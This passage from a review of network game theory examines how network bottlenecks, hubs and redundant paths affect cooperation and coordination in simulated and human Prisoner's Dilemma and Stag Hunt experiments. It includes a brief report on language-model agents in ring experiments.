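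On the random network, a player's neighbours are rarely linked to each other, so blocks can't form. Above a T of about 1.5, most of the groups that last are complete stars, in which a player and all eight of its neighbours cooperate. The centre earns 8. Each of the others earns only 1, but keeps cooperating because the centre is its richest neighbour. A defector next to the star earns T from the outer player it exploits, and keeps defecting because that player earns only 1. The second most common lasting group is a double star, with two linked centres and 14 other cooperators. These two shapes made up 78 per cent of the lasting groups at T = 1.6 and 90 per cent at T = 1.8.

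Between T = 1.65 and T = 1.95, two or three groups per run survived on the random network, far more than on the grid. The difference probably comes from the payoffs. At these values of T, a defector needs five cooperating neighbours to earn more than 8. A defector beside a 3 × 3 block may already have three, so two stray cooperators are enough, whereas a defector beside a star usually has one and needs four more.

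The centre of a star has no more links than any other player in the network, but it earns more because more of its neighbours cooperate. Large payoff differences between neighbours therefore protect cooperators under unconditional imitation. Hubs routinely produce such differences, while a random start among players of equal degree produces very few that last. The protection also depends on the copying rule, because under the replicator rule a player at the edge of a star would sometimes compare itself with a defector and copy it, so the star would not stay frozen.

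Cooperation on the grid had already halved by T = 1.6, although blocks can still grow there. Segovia-Martin explains that most irregular groups stop expanding at about this point, and treats 5 − 3T as the speed at which the remaining blocks grow. But under unconditional imitation, a straight border moves by a whole row per round whenever 5 exceeds 3T, however small the margin. Defection spreading from notches in cooperating regions probably also contributes. From T = 1.6 upwards, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns at least as much as any cooperator can, so defection can spread from these notches while cooperation spreads across the regions' straight edges. This would fit the 60 or so unstable groups per run that Segovia-Martin counted after 100 rounds.

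Cooperation falls in steps because of these same payoffs. A cooperator earns a whole number up to 8 and a defector earns T times a whole number up to 8, so which of them earns more can change only where T passes a ratio of two of these whole numbers, such as 8/5, 5/3 or 7/4. No such ratio lies between 7/4 and 2, and the results from T = 1.8 to T = 1.95 are identical.

### Thin lines of defectors

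At low temptation the grid can limit cooperation. At T = 1, about 5 per cent of the players still defected after 100 rounds, because lines of defectors one player wide never disappeared. In a straight line, each defector has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6. The cooperators beside the line have five cooperating neighbours and earn 5, so no defector copies them. These cooperators don't switch to defection either, because their cooperating neighbours on the other side earn 8.

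Such a line can also last in the Stag Hunt. At T = 0.6 and S = −0.6, a defector in the line earns 3.6 because it exploits cooperators on both sides, as Gita exploited both Dan and Eva in the eight-person network. The cooperators beside it earn 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. A wide region of defectors would shrink at the same payoffs, because each defector at its border exploits only three cooperators and earns 1.8.

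In the Stag Hunt, however, the line shrinks from its open ends. The defector at an end earns 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, while the cooperator just beyond it has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 6.4. Only a line that closes on itself, for instance by running all the way round the grid, can last. With T at or above 1 and S = 0, an open end also holds, because the defector there earns at least 7 and the cooperator beyond it earns 7.

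So even on a grid where all degrees are equal and alternative routes are everywhere, imitation can leave a population divided, as long as the defecting region is very thin.

### Players who work out their own best reply

Under best response, a player chooses the strategy that would earn more against what the neighbours are currently doing. Unlike copying a successful neighbour, this doesn't require knowing what the neighbours earned. With n cooperating neighbours out of k, cooperating earns n + (k − n)S and defecting earns nT. In the Stag Hunt, a player therefore cooperates if the share of cooperating neighbours, n/k, is above the mixed point, which equals T along the line S = −T. If the share equals the mixed point, the player keeps the current strategy.

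In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the better reply whatever the neighbours do, so everyone defects on every network, with or without bottlenecks. In the Stag Hunt, bottlenecks can still help or harm cooperation, but they are not always in the same places as under imitation.

Take the eight-person network again, with T = 0.6, S = −0.6 and Ana, Ben, Cleo and Finn as the initial cooperators. Players now update one at a time in random order. Three of Ana's five neighbours cooperate, which is exactly the threshold, so she doesn't change. Dan and Eva each have one cooperating neighbour out of two, which is too few, and Gita has none. Only Finn and Hugo want to switch, and the outcome depends on who moves first:

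- If Hugo moves first, Hugo cooperates, because Finn does. Finn now has two cooperating neighbours and stays. Five people cooperate permanently, while Dan, Eva and Gita defect.
- If Finn moves first, Finn defects. Ana is left with two cooperating neighbours out of five and defects when her turn comes. Ben and Cleo follow, and nobody cooperates.

Under unconditional imitation, Hugo and Gita kept defecting. Under best response, a leaf does not block cooperation, because it does what its only neighbour does. Dan, Eva and Gita keep defecting because Dan and Eva have half of their links inside the group and Gita has all of hers there.

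Forks block cooperation at the same payoffs under imitation and best response. Suppose someone has one cooperating neighbour with a high payoff and n defecting leaves. Cooperating earns this person 1 + nS and defecting earns T, so the best reply is to cooperate if T < 1 + nS. Under imitation, the leaves copy a cooperator in that position if the same condition holds. If it fails, the middle person cooperates and the leaves defect under imitation, while all of them defect under best response. The equal thresholds support a brief remark by Roca and colleagues in the PGP study that coordination fails in similar ranges of payoffs under best response.

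### Borders that freeze on a grid

In their earlier simulations of best response, Roca and colleagues found almost no effect of network structure when half of the players started as cooperators. When a third started as cooperators, however, some Stag Hunts on the eight-neighbour grid ended in divided populations.

At a straight border, each defector has three cooperating neighbours out of eight and each cooperator has five. The defectors switch if the mixed point is below 3/8, and the cooperators switch if it is above 5/8. Between these values the border stays where it is, which along S = −T means for T from 3/8 to 5/8. The border is less mobile than under unconditional imitation, where cooperation would cross it at T = 0.6 because the defectors earn 1.8 and see the cooperators opposite them earning 3.2. A defector choosing a best reply would keep defecting, since it would earn 3 − 3 = 0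 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting.

A single step in the border sets it moving again. The defector in the angle of the step has four cooperating neighbours out of eight and switches if the mixed point is below 1/2. Above 1/2, the cooperator at the step switches instead. A population therefore stays divided only if its borders have no such steps. As Roca and colleagues enlarged the grid, the proportion of runs that ended divided became negligible. They saw no divided populations on grids with four or six neighbours per player, or on random and scale-free networks. However, none of these networks was a tree, and Roca and colleagues did not run this rule on the PGP network.

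When neither strategy has an advantage, random networks can stay divided too. *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks* studies a rule under which people adopt the majority opinion among their neighbours, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/2. On random networks, some runs never reached agreement and ended with two camps of nearly equal size, with some people still switching between them. Small isolated communities can't explain this, because they would leave a large majority and a few pockets of dissent. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* finds that agreement on random networks requires a minimum number of links per player, whether players use best response, the replicator rule or unconditional imitation.

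### Hubs that end disagreement and hubs that preserve it

The effect of unequal degrees on players who choose best responses depends on whether the hubs have followers of their own. Xia and colleagues found that more clustering and more heterogeneity each reduce the number of stable states, in which nobody wants to switch. They counted these states in networks with 30 players and a mean degree of 4, at thresholds of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.49, using 50 networks per setting. A player's best response depends on the payoffs only through the threshold, so their counts also apply to a Stag Hunt with the same mixed point.

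Xia and colleagues varied clustering by starting from a ring and swapping links without changing any player's degree. They varied heterogeneity by growing networks in which a newcomer chooses each contact with a probability proportional to the contact's degree raised to a power γ. Setting γ = 1 gives the Barabási–Albert method, and higher values give networks closer to a star. They explain that a strategy shared by two linked players spreads easily to their common neighbours, so a clustered network tends to behave as one large group. In a heterogeneous network, most players follow the hubs, and there are fewer hubs when links are more concentrated.

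Their chain of hubs seems to show the opposite, because each hub and its leaves can settle on either strategy, whatever the other hubs and their leaves do. Suppose every hub has six links, four of them to leaves (five for the hubs at the two ends). Then this holds along S = −T for any T from 1/3 to 2/3, and a chain of ten hubs again has 1,024 stable states.

The stable states disappear in stages as T moves out of this range. Between 1/6 and 1/3, a defecting hub switches to cooperation if the hubs on both sides cooperate, but keeps defecting if only one does, which leaves 351 stable states. Below 1/6, one cooperating neighbouring hub is enough to make a defecting hub switch, and only the two uniform states remain. The same happens to cooperating hubs as T rises above 2/3 and then above 5/6.

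Alternative paths explain why the chain and the 30-player networks give different results. The chain has 52 players and 51 links, so cutting any link divides it. Each of the 30-player networks has about 60 links and 31 independent loops. In networks grown to a mean degree of 4, each newcomer adds about two links, so few players depend on a single hub. More unequal degrees then put more players under the influence of the same few hubs, and they end up agreeing. In the chain, each hub has followers whom nobody else can reach.

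Scarce paths alone do not produce many stable states, however. Xia and colleagues also compared tree networks of 50 players at a threshold of 0.37. A single star has two stable states, because everyone follows the hub. A chain of eight hubs with five leaves each (six at the ends) has 256. A plain line has only two, because a player at the border between two strategies has one neighbour using each, and the strategy that needs only 37 per cent of the neighbours spreads. The average distance between players is short in the star and long in the line, and they find that the number of stable states peaks in between.

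As with the bottlenecks under imitation, whether the divided chain helps cooperation depends on T. At T = 0.4, defecting groups can persist in the chain even though they would switch to cooperation in a fully mixed population that starts with half its members cooperating. At T = 0.6, the chain can preserve cooperating groups that would otherwise disappear.

Imitators would divide the same chain differently. At T = 0.6 and S = −0.6, a hub at the edge of a cooperating region earns 4 + 1 − 0.6 = 4.4, while the defecting hub next to it earns 0.6, so under unconditional imitation the defecting hub switches to cooperation. Its payoff then falls to 1 − 0.6 − 2.4 = −2, while each of its four leaves earns 0.6 and keeps defecting. The next hub also earns 0.6, so it does not copy a neighbour earning −2. Cooperation therefore spreads to one more hub, but not to its leaves, and goes no further.

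Under best response, extra links can also help simply by raising the share of a player's neighbours who cooperate. If a defecting hub between two cooperating hubs gains a link to one more cooperator, three of its seven neighbours cooperate, and it switches if T is below 3/7. At T = 0.4, one extra link is therefore enough to convert the hub and then its leaves. Under imitation, a second route to a defector can hinder cooperation, because the defector then exploits two people. This does not happen under best response in the Stag Hunt, where another cooperating neighbour always makes cooperating more attractive. Gita, for example, would cooperate as soon as Dan and Eva did.

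A hub and its leaves are an example of an atom, which *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (Jackson and Storms, 2017) defines as a group of people who behave alike in every stable state. A group can keep a behaviour that the rest of the network rejects exactly when every member has at least the threshold share of their links inside the group and everyone outside has less than that share of their links leading into it. For example, if people adopt a new technology when at least a third of their friends do, a group can adopt it alone if each member has at least a third of their friends in the group and no outsider does.

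Atoms change with the threshold, whereas the usual methods for finding communities give the same answer for any behaviour. So the communities that Lozano and colleagues found in the email and PGP networks by maximising modularity may not be the groups that would hold out together in a given game. Jackson and Storms also followed two sets of networks over time and found that links within atoms were more likely to last than links between them. If this is general, the divisions in a network could deepen as it changes.

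*Structured Coordination Games on Planar Graphs* (2026) gives bottlenecks a more formal counterpart by showing that the stable states of a coordination game correspond to local versions of a minimum cut, a division of the network in two that severs as few links as possible. If matching a neighbour is worth the same on either strategy, a state is stable when no single player can reduce the number of links between unlike players by switching. In the chain of hubs, a state in which neighbouring hubs play different strategies severs nine links. If a hub inside the chain switched alone, it would agree with its two neighbouring hubs but disagree with its four leaves, raising the number of severed links to 11. The state is therefore stable, even though a uniform population would sever no links.

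### Languages that hold out

Castelló, Toivonen and colleagues (2007) used the term "topological traps" three years before the PGP study, in *Anomalous lifetime distributions and topological traps in ordering dynamics*, a study of how languages compete. They simulated people who speak language A, language B or both. Nobody earns a payoff, and neither language is better than the other. Someone who speaks only A becomes bilingual with a probability equal to half the share of neighbours who speak only B. A bilingual person gives up B with a probability equal to half the share of neighbours who speak A, including those who are bilingual. The same rules apply with A and B swapped. Because people must become bilingual before they can switch languages, changes happen mainly at the borders between groups.

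The networks had up to 40,000 people and grew much like the social networks of Antonioni and Tomassini, where coordination nearly always succeeded. But only 5 per cent of newcomers started with two random contacts, compared with half in Antonioni and Tomassini's networks, so there were fewer links between communities. Nearly a quarter of newcomers arrived with a single link, compared with one in 12 in the other study. These differences may help to explain why traps were common in these networks and rare in Antonioni and Tomassini's, although the players also followed different rules.

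In simulations by Castelló and colleagues, communities with few links to the rest often kept a minority language long after everyone else had settled on the other one. The share of runs still undecided after time t fell in proportion to t^(−1.3), or only about twentyfold for each tenfold increase in t, so there was no typical time to agreement. When the researchers shuffled the links but kept everyone's degree, agreement came up to several orders of magnitude sooner.

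Under a simpler rule, where people adopt the language of a random neighbour, communities did not have this effect. Whole communities changed language fairly quickly, and agreement took about as long as on shuffled networks. The traps therefore need a rule under which a community's majority keeps its members from switching, and imitating successful neighbours is only one such rule.

*Broad lifetime distributions for ordering dynamics in complex networks* (Toivonen, Castelló and colleagues, 2008) looked for the structures responsible by running the same language model on random networks. With a mean degree of 10, the number of undecided runs fell exponentially, with a typical lifetime. With a mean degree of 5, some runs lasted far longer, and the holdouts were mostly in branches, the tree-like parts connected to the rest of the network through one person. Removing the branches, by keeping only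 the 2-core, eliminated the long delays. This is more direct evidence that branches are responsible than Roca and colleagues' count of people outside the 2-core, because it compares each network with a version that lacks them. Branches with forks also held out longer than unforked branches of the same length.

They then built networks out of cliques. The time a clique resisted outside pressure grew rapidly with the ratio

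r = s(s − 1)/l,

where s is the number of members and l the number of links leading out. A clique of six with ten outside links and a clique of four with four outside links both have r = 3, and they held out for about equally long. When all cliques had the same size and the same number of outside links, the undecided runs again died out exponentially, so communities alone did not produce the extreme delays. When cliques differed in their number of outside links, the delays became more varied, and when their sizes differed widely, the power law returned, with exponents between about 0.9 and 1.5.

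Although each kind of trap has a typical lifetime, a mixture of many kinds does not. Roca and colleagues explain the gradual slope on the PGP network in the same way, with thresholds of T in place of lifetimes. In the clique networks, large cliques also repeatedly converted smaller neighbouring cliques to the minority language, which shielded the large cliques from the majority.

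## Do people behave like the simulated players?

The evidence that bottlenecks affect cooperation comes from simulations in which every player follows the same fixed rule. People behave differently, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They don't seem to pay much attention to what their neighbours earn, and in most experiments the network they played on made no difference, though there is one important exception. Evidence on how people play the Stag Hunt, where bottlenecks do the most harm, is limited.

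### 1,229 students on two networks

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tested whether hubs, which help simulated players cooperate, also help people cooperate. They had 1,229 students aged 17 or 18, from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, play for money through a web page. On a 25 × 25 grid whose opposite edges join, 625 students played with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network where people had between 2 and 16 neighbours and the share with k neighbours was proportional to k^(−2.7).

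Two cooperators got 7 each, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and every other payoff was 0. On the scale used here, T is 1.43 and S is 0. The students saw two colours instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect", and chose one colour for all their neighbours. If they took longer than 20 seconds, the computer chose for them, usually by repeating their last move. This happened in about one move in ten.

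The students played 51 rounds with the same neighbours. Cooperation started at around 60 per cent, dropped quickly to about 40 per cent and then fell slowly to about 30 per cent. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical. Students with many neighbours didn't clearly cooperate more or less than others, although there were too few of them to be sure.

As a control, the same students then played 59 rounds with new neighbours each time but always the same number of them. Cooperation was low from the start, again on both networks. This control is hard to interpret because the students already had 51 rounds of experience. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) had a cleaner design, in which fresh groups of 16 German students played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 grid. Fifteen groups had fixed neighbours, and ten had neighbours who changed every round. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues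 (2012) analysed the decisions of all 400 players in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*. Cooperation was similar whether neighbours were fixed or not.

The Aragón experiment has a more serious limitation as a test of hubs. In simulations, neighbours copy a cooperating hub because its total payoff is large. The students couldn't see their neighbours' total payoffs. The screen showed each neighbour's earnings divided by that neighbour's number of links and multiplied by the viewer's own number, to hide how many links the neighbour had.

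Suppose a cooperating hub has 16 neighbours, eight of whom cooperate. It earns 8 × 7 = 56, but a neighbour with two links sees 56/16 × 2 = 7. If that person's other neighbour is a defector with two links who exploits one cooperator, the screen shows 10 for the defector. The defector looks more successful, although the hub earned more than five times as much. Networks with hubs also lost their advantage in simulations when players compared average payoffs. The result in Aragón therefore doesn't rule out that people would copy a hub if they could see its total earnings.

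### What the students responded to

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that students' next moves depended on their own last move and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, but not on the largest gap in earnings per link that they could see among their neighbours. They call this moody conditional cooperation, "conditional" because people cooperate more when others do and "moody" because their own last move also influences them.

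Straight lines fitted to the students' choices give these chances of cooperating in the next round:

| Last move | Network | If no neighbour cooperated | If all neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Grid | 46% | 58% |
| Cooperated | Unequal degrees | 48% | 60% |
| Defected | Grid | 35% | 20% |
| Defected | Unequal degrees | 31% | 28% |

People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if their neighbours cooperated too. People who had just defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when they had many cooperating neighbours to exploit.

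These numbers explain why the network made no difference. Suppose a share c of the population cooperates, and cooperators and defectors have the same share of cooperating neighbours. On the grid, the share of cooperators in the next round is

c(0.457 + 0.122c) + (1 − c)(0.350 − 0.149c),

which equals c when c is about 0.37. The same calculation for the other network gives 0.39. The number of neighbours appears nowhere in the formula.

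A network could still matter by bringing cooperators together, but people responded too weakly to their neighbours for this to have much effect. Even if cooperators on the grid had only cooperating neighbours and defectors had only defecting ones, the share of cooperators would settle at 0.350/(1 − 0.579 + 0.350), or about 0.45. This separation could not last, because each cooperator with only cooperating neighbours had a 58 per cent chance of cooperating again, and the probability that ten of them would all do so is about 0.4 per cent. This probability would be higher for a group of especially steady cooperators, and a few students did cooperate in more than 70 per cent of rounds.

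In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro and three co-authors had predicted that the network would not affect cooperation. Their model mixes moody conditional cooperators with people who nearly always cooperate and people who nearly always defect. It doesn't predict the slow decline in cooperation after the first few rounds, which probably came from conditional cooperators giving up and defecting for good.

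*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) compared the Aragón grid with the German one and with a 13 × 13 grid in Madrid, where each player had eight neighbours. Cooperation fell from between 55 and 70 per cent at the start to between 15 and 35 per cent at the end. All three data sets were consistent with moody conditional cooperation, although the Madrid grid has a clustering coefficient of 0.43 and the other two have no clustering.

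Separating people into closed groups didn't increase cooperation either. In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) had 24 people at a time pay into common pots shared with their neighbours. The five networks ranged from unconnected cliques to a random network where everyone had the same number of neighbours. Over 113 experiments, the network had no significant effect on average contributions. If isolation protected cooperation among people as it does in simulations, the cliques should have contributed more.

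### Do people copy richer neighbours?

Grujić and colleagues found little evidence in the grid experiments that players copy the best earner in their neighbourhood. A player's move matched the best earner's last move between 63 and 76 per cent of the time, but many matches happen by chance because there are only two moves. When the researchers shuffled the players' positions on the grid 1,000 times, keeping each player's sequence of moves, the shuffled players matched about as often as the real ones.

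Grujić and colleagues also tested a copying rule like the one in Kleineberg's simulations, and it fitted the German data well. However, simulated moody conditional cooperators, who ignore payoffs, produced much the same pattern. Simulated copiers did not show moody conditional cooperation, so the researchers prefer the explanation without copying.

In all these experiments, players saw some measure of their neighbours' earnings. In *Do people imitate when making decisions*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had nine groups of 16 people, mostly students in Brussels, play 50 rounds on a 4 × 4 grid. Five groups saw what their neighbours had earned, but four saw only their neighbours' moves. In both cases cooperation fell from 50 per cent to around 30 per cent within about ten rounds.

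Seeing earnings affected who changed their move. In Grujić and Lenaerts's fitted model, a player who earned the same as the neighbour changed their move about 29 per cent of the time. With a gap of ten points, the chance rose to 35 per cent if players couldn't see earnings and 44 per cent if they could. For comparison, a player who cooperated with four cooperators earned 20 points in a round.

People probably take some account of a neighbour's success when they can see it, though Grujić and Lenaerts caution that seeing someone earn more may simply provoke a stronger emotional reaction. The effect is also much weaker than the simulations assume, and blocks of cooperators can't hold together if people copy their best neighbour only somewhat more often than chance.

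Cooperators at the edge of a cluster also have a reason to defect that doesn't depend on how rich the neighboring defector is. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a grid with empty places. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because the cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating being cheated.

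This undermines the step in the bottleneck argument that relies on unequal payoffs. If people hardly compare earnings, there is no special reason for cooperation to stop at a link between unequal neighbours, and hubs lose their influence too.

The argument about scarce alternative paths holds for several ways people might choose their moves. Most people in a region with a single entrance have no contact with anyone outside it, so if the region defects, they see only defectors. That can keep them defecting whether they copy their neighbours' moves, respond to the number of cooperators or choose the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, though, people responded only weakly to their neighbours and often changed their move for no visible reason.

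### Rings on which cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues argue in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) that most earlier experiments failed because their payoffs were too unfavourable. They tested the rule b/c > k, where b is the benefit to each neighbour, c is the cost per neighbour and k is the number of neighbours each person has. Allen and colleagues' formula reduces to this rule in a large population where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

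Rand and colleagues placed people on a ring and linked each person to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points. Everyone saw their neighbours' moves and total payoffs.

Their first experiment had 109 participants at Yale, in groups of about eight, who played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and b/c = 6. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours were fixed and declined when they were reshuffled every round. In the second, 1,163 people recruited online played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, with every combination of k = 2, 4 or 6 neighbours and b/c = 2, 4 or 6. With fixed neighbours, cooperation levelled off in the three combinations where b/c was greater than k and kept falling in the other six. When neighbours were reshuffled, it fell even where b/c was greater than k.

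Where cooperation lasted, cooperators had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. This resembles the clustering in simulations, but it could have arisen without copying. If b/c is greater than k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to repay the cost of cooperating. With two neighbours and a benefit of 60, a player pays 20 and gets 60 from one cooperator. With six neighbours and a benefit of 20, the player pays 60 and needs four cooperators to come out ahead. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may simply keep cooperating as long as it doesn't leave them worse off than if everyone defected.

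To compare this with other experiments, Rand and colleagues use a version of the ratio that works for any Prisoner's Dilemma. On the S–T scale it is

(1 + T − S)/(T − S − 1),

which gives 2.43/0.43 ≈ 5.67 for the payoffs in Aragón.

| Experiment | Neighbours | Ratio | Ratio greater than neighbours? | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, three combinations online | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes | Levelled off |
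| Rand and colleagues, the other six | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | No | Kept falling |
| German grids | 4 | 3 | No | Fell to about 15% |
| Madrid grid | 8 | 5.67 | No | Fell to between 15% and 35% |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 2.67 | No | Same on all networks |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | Fell to about 30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal degrees | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Yes | Fell to about 30% |
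| Grujić and Lenaerts | 4 | 5 | Yes | Fell to between 30% and 40% |

As the rule predicts, cooperation failed whenever the ratio was too low, but it also failed in three cases where the ratio was high enough. Rand and colleagues object that the Aragón experiment had only one group on each network, and that school students may have experimented more than older players. The Brussels experiment had nine groups of mostly university students, so neither objection applies to it.

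A more promising explanation is that people sometimes change their move for no apparent reason, which breaks up groups of cooperators. Where cooperation lasted on the rings, a cooperator with only cooperating neighbours defected 5.1 per cent of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, the ratio must exceed 4.99 when everyone has four neighbours. The ratio in Brussels was 5, so slightly more random switching would have made it too low. In Aragón, cooperators in the same position defected about 42 per cent of the time.

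This preserves the rule but makes it less useful for prediction, because the switching rate depends on the payoffs. In the combinations where b/c was at most k, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected 14.1 per cent of the time.

Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, repeated the ring experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and neither reproduced the human pattern. They told each model to act as a human in a laboratory, used groups of 8 for the longer games and 25 for the shorter ones, and ran each setting five times. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs and number of neighbours. GPT-4 cooperated a lot with two neighbours and a high b/c ratio, and much less as the number of neighbours rose. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, it cooperated more when its neighbours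 changed every round than on the fixed ring, the reverse of what people did. Both models are now several generations old.

### Coordination games and the missing test

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bottleneck can at best protect cooperation, and people in these experiments rarely formed lasting groups that it could protect. The Stag Hunt is the more important test because a bottleneck there can also hold cooperation back.

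Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, had people play the Stag Hunt in the laboratory on a random network and on a highly clustered one made up largely of cliques. The clustered network reached the better outcome more often in simulations, but not when people played. People didn't simply choose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves. When Antonioni and colleagues gave simulated players the rule that people had followed, the simulations matched the laboratory results. This shows how much predictions about networks depend on using the right rule, but the study concerns clustering and doesn't test for bottlenecks.

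Cassar (2007) ran coordination and cooperation games on regular, random and small-world networks with four neighbours per player. According to Grujić and colleagues, cooperation was low in this study too, and people's moves depended on their own previous moves. Connected networks with that many links have plenty of loops, so they can have few bottlenecks.

People might also escape a trap more easily than simulated players do. On the rings, defectors whose neighbours all defected still tried cooperating about 16 per cent of the time. In Tomassini and Pestelacci's simulations of the Stag Hunt, a 2 per cent chance of error ended most divisions. If people experimented as much in a Stag Hunt as they did on the rings, few regions would stay trapped for long. But they may well experiment less once their neighbours have settled on the safe choice.

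None of these experiments varied redundant paths directly in a social dilemma. Some coordination experiments changed the number of routes and the number of neighbours together, so either could explain any difference in results between their networks. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015), pairs of neighbours earned money by giving the same name to a picture, and each person had anything from four neighbours to the whole group. *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* (2018) compares random networks in which people had an average of 5.1 or 2.6 neighbours.

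The closest design is in *Experimental study of the impact of historical information in human coordination* (2012), where people had three minutes to colour a network with two colours so that no two neighbours matched. The networks included a line, a single loop, and a "barbell" of two loops joined by one link. Cutting any link splits the line, but the barbell splits only if the joining link is cut, and cutting a single link never splits the loop.

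This task can produce a coordination failure like those on the PGP network. Each half of the barbell can be coloured correctly in two ways, and if the halves end up with colourings that don't fit together, the two people on the link between them clash while everyone else is satisfied. But neither colouring is better, so nobody is stuck with a worse strategy, unlike in the Stag Hunt. The experiment was also designed to study how people use the history of the game.

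A small network would be enough for a direct test. Ten people with three neighbours each can form two groups of five joined by a single link, or a network that stays connected whichever link is cut. Playing the same Stag Hunt on both networks would vary the availability of alternative paths while keeping everyone's number of neighbours the same.
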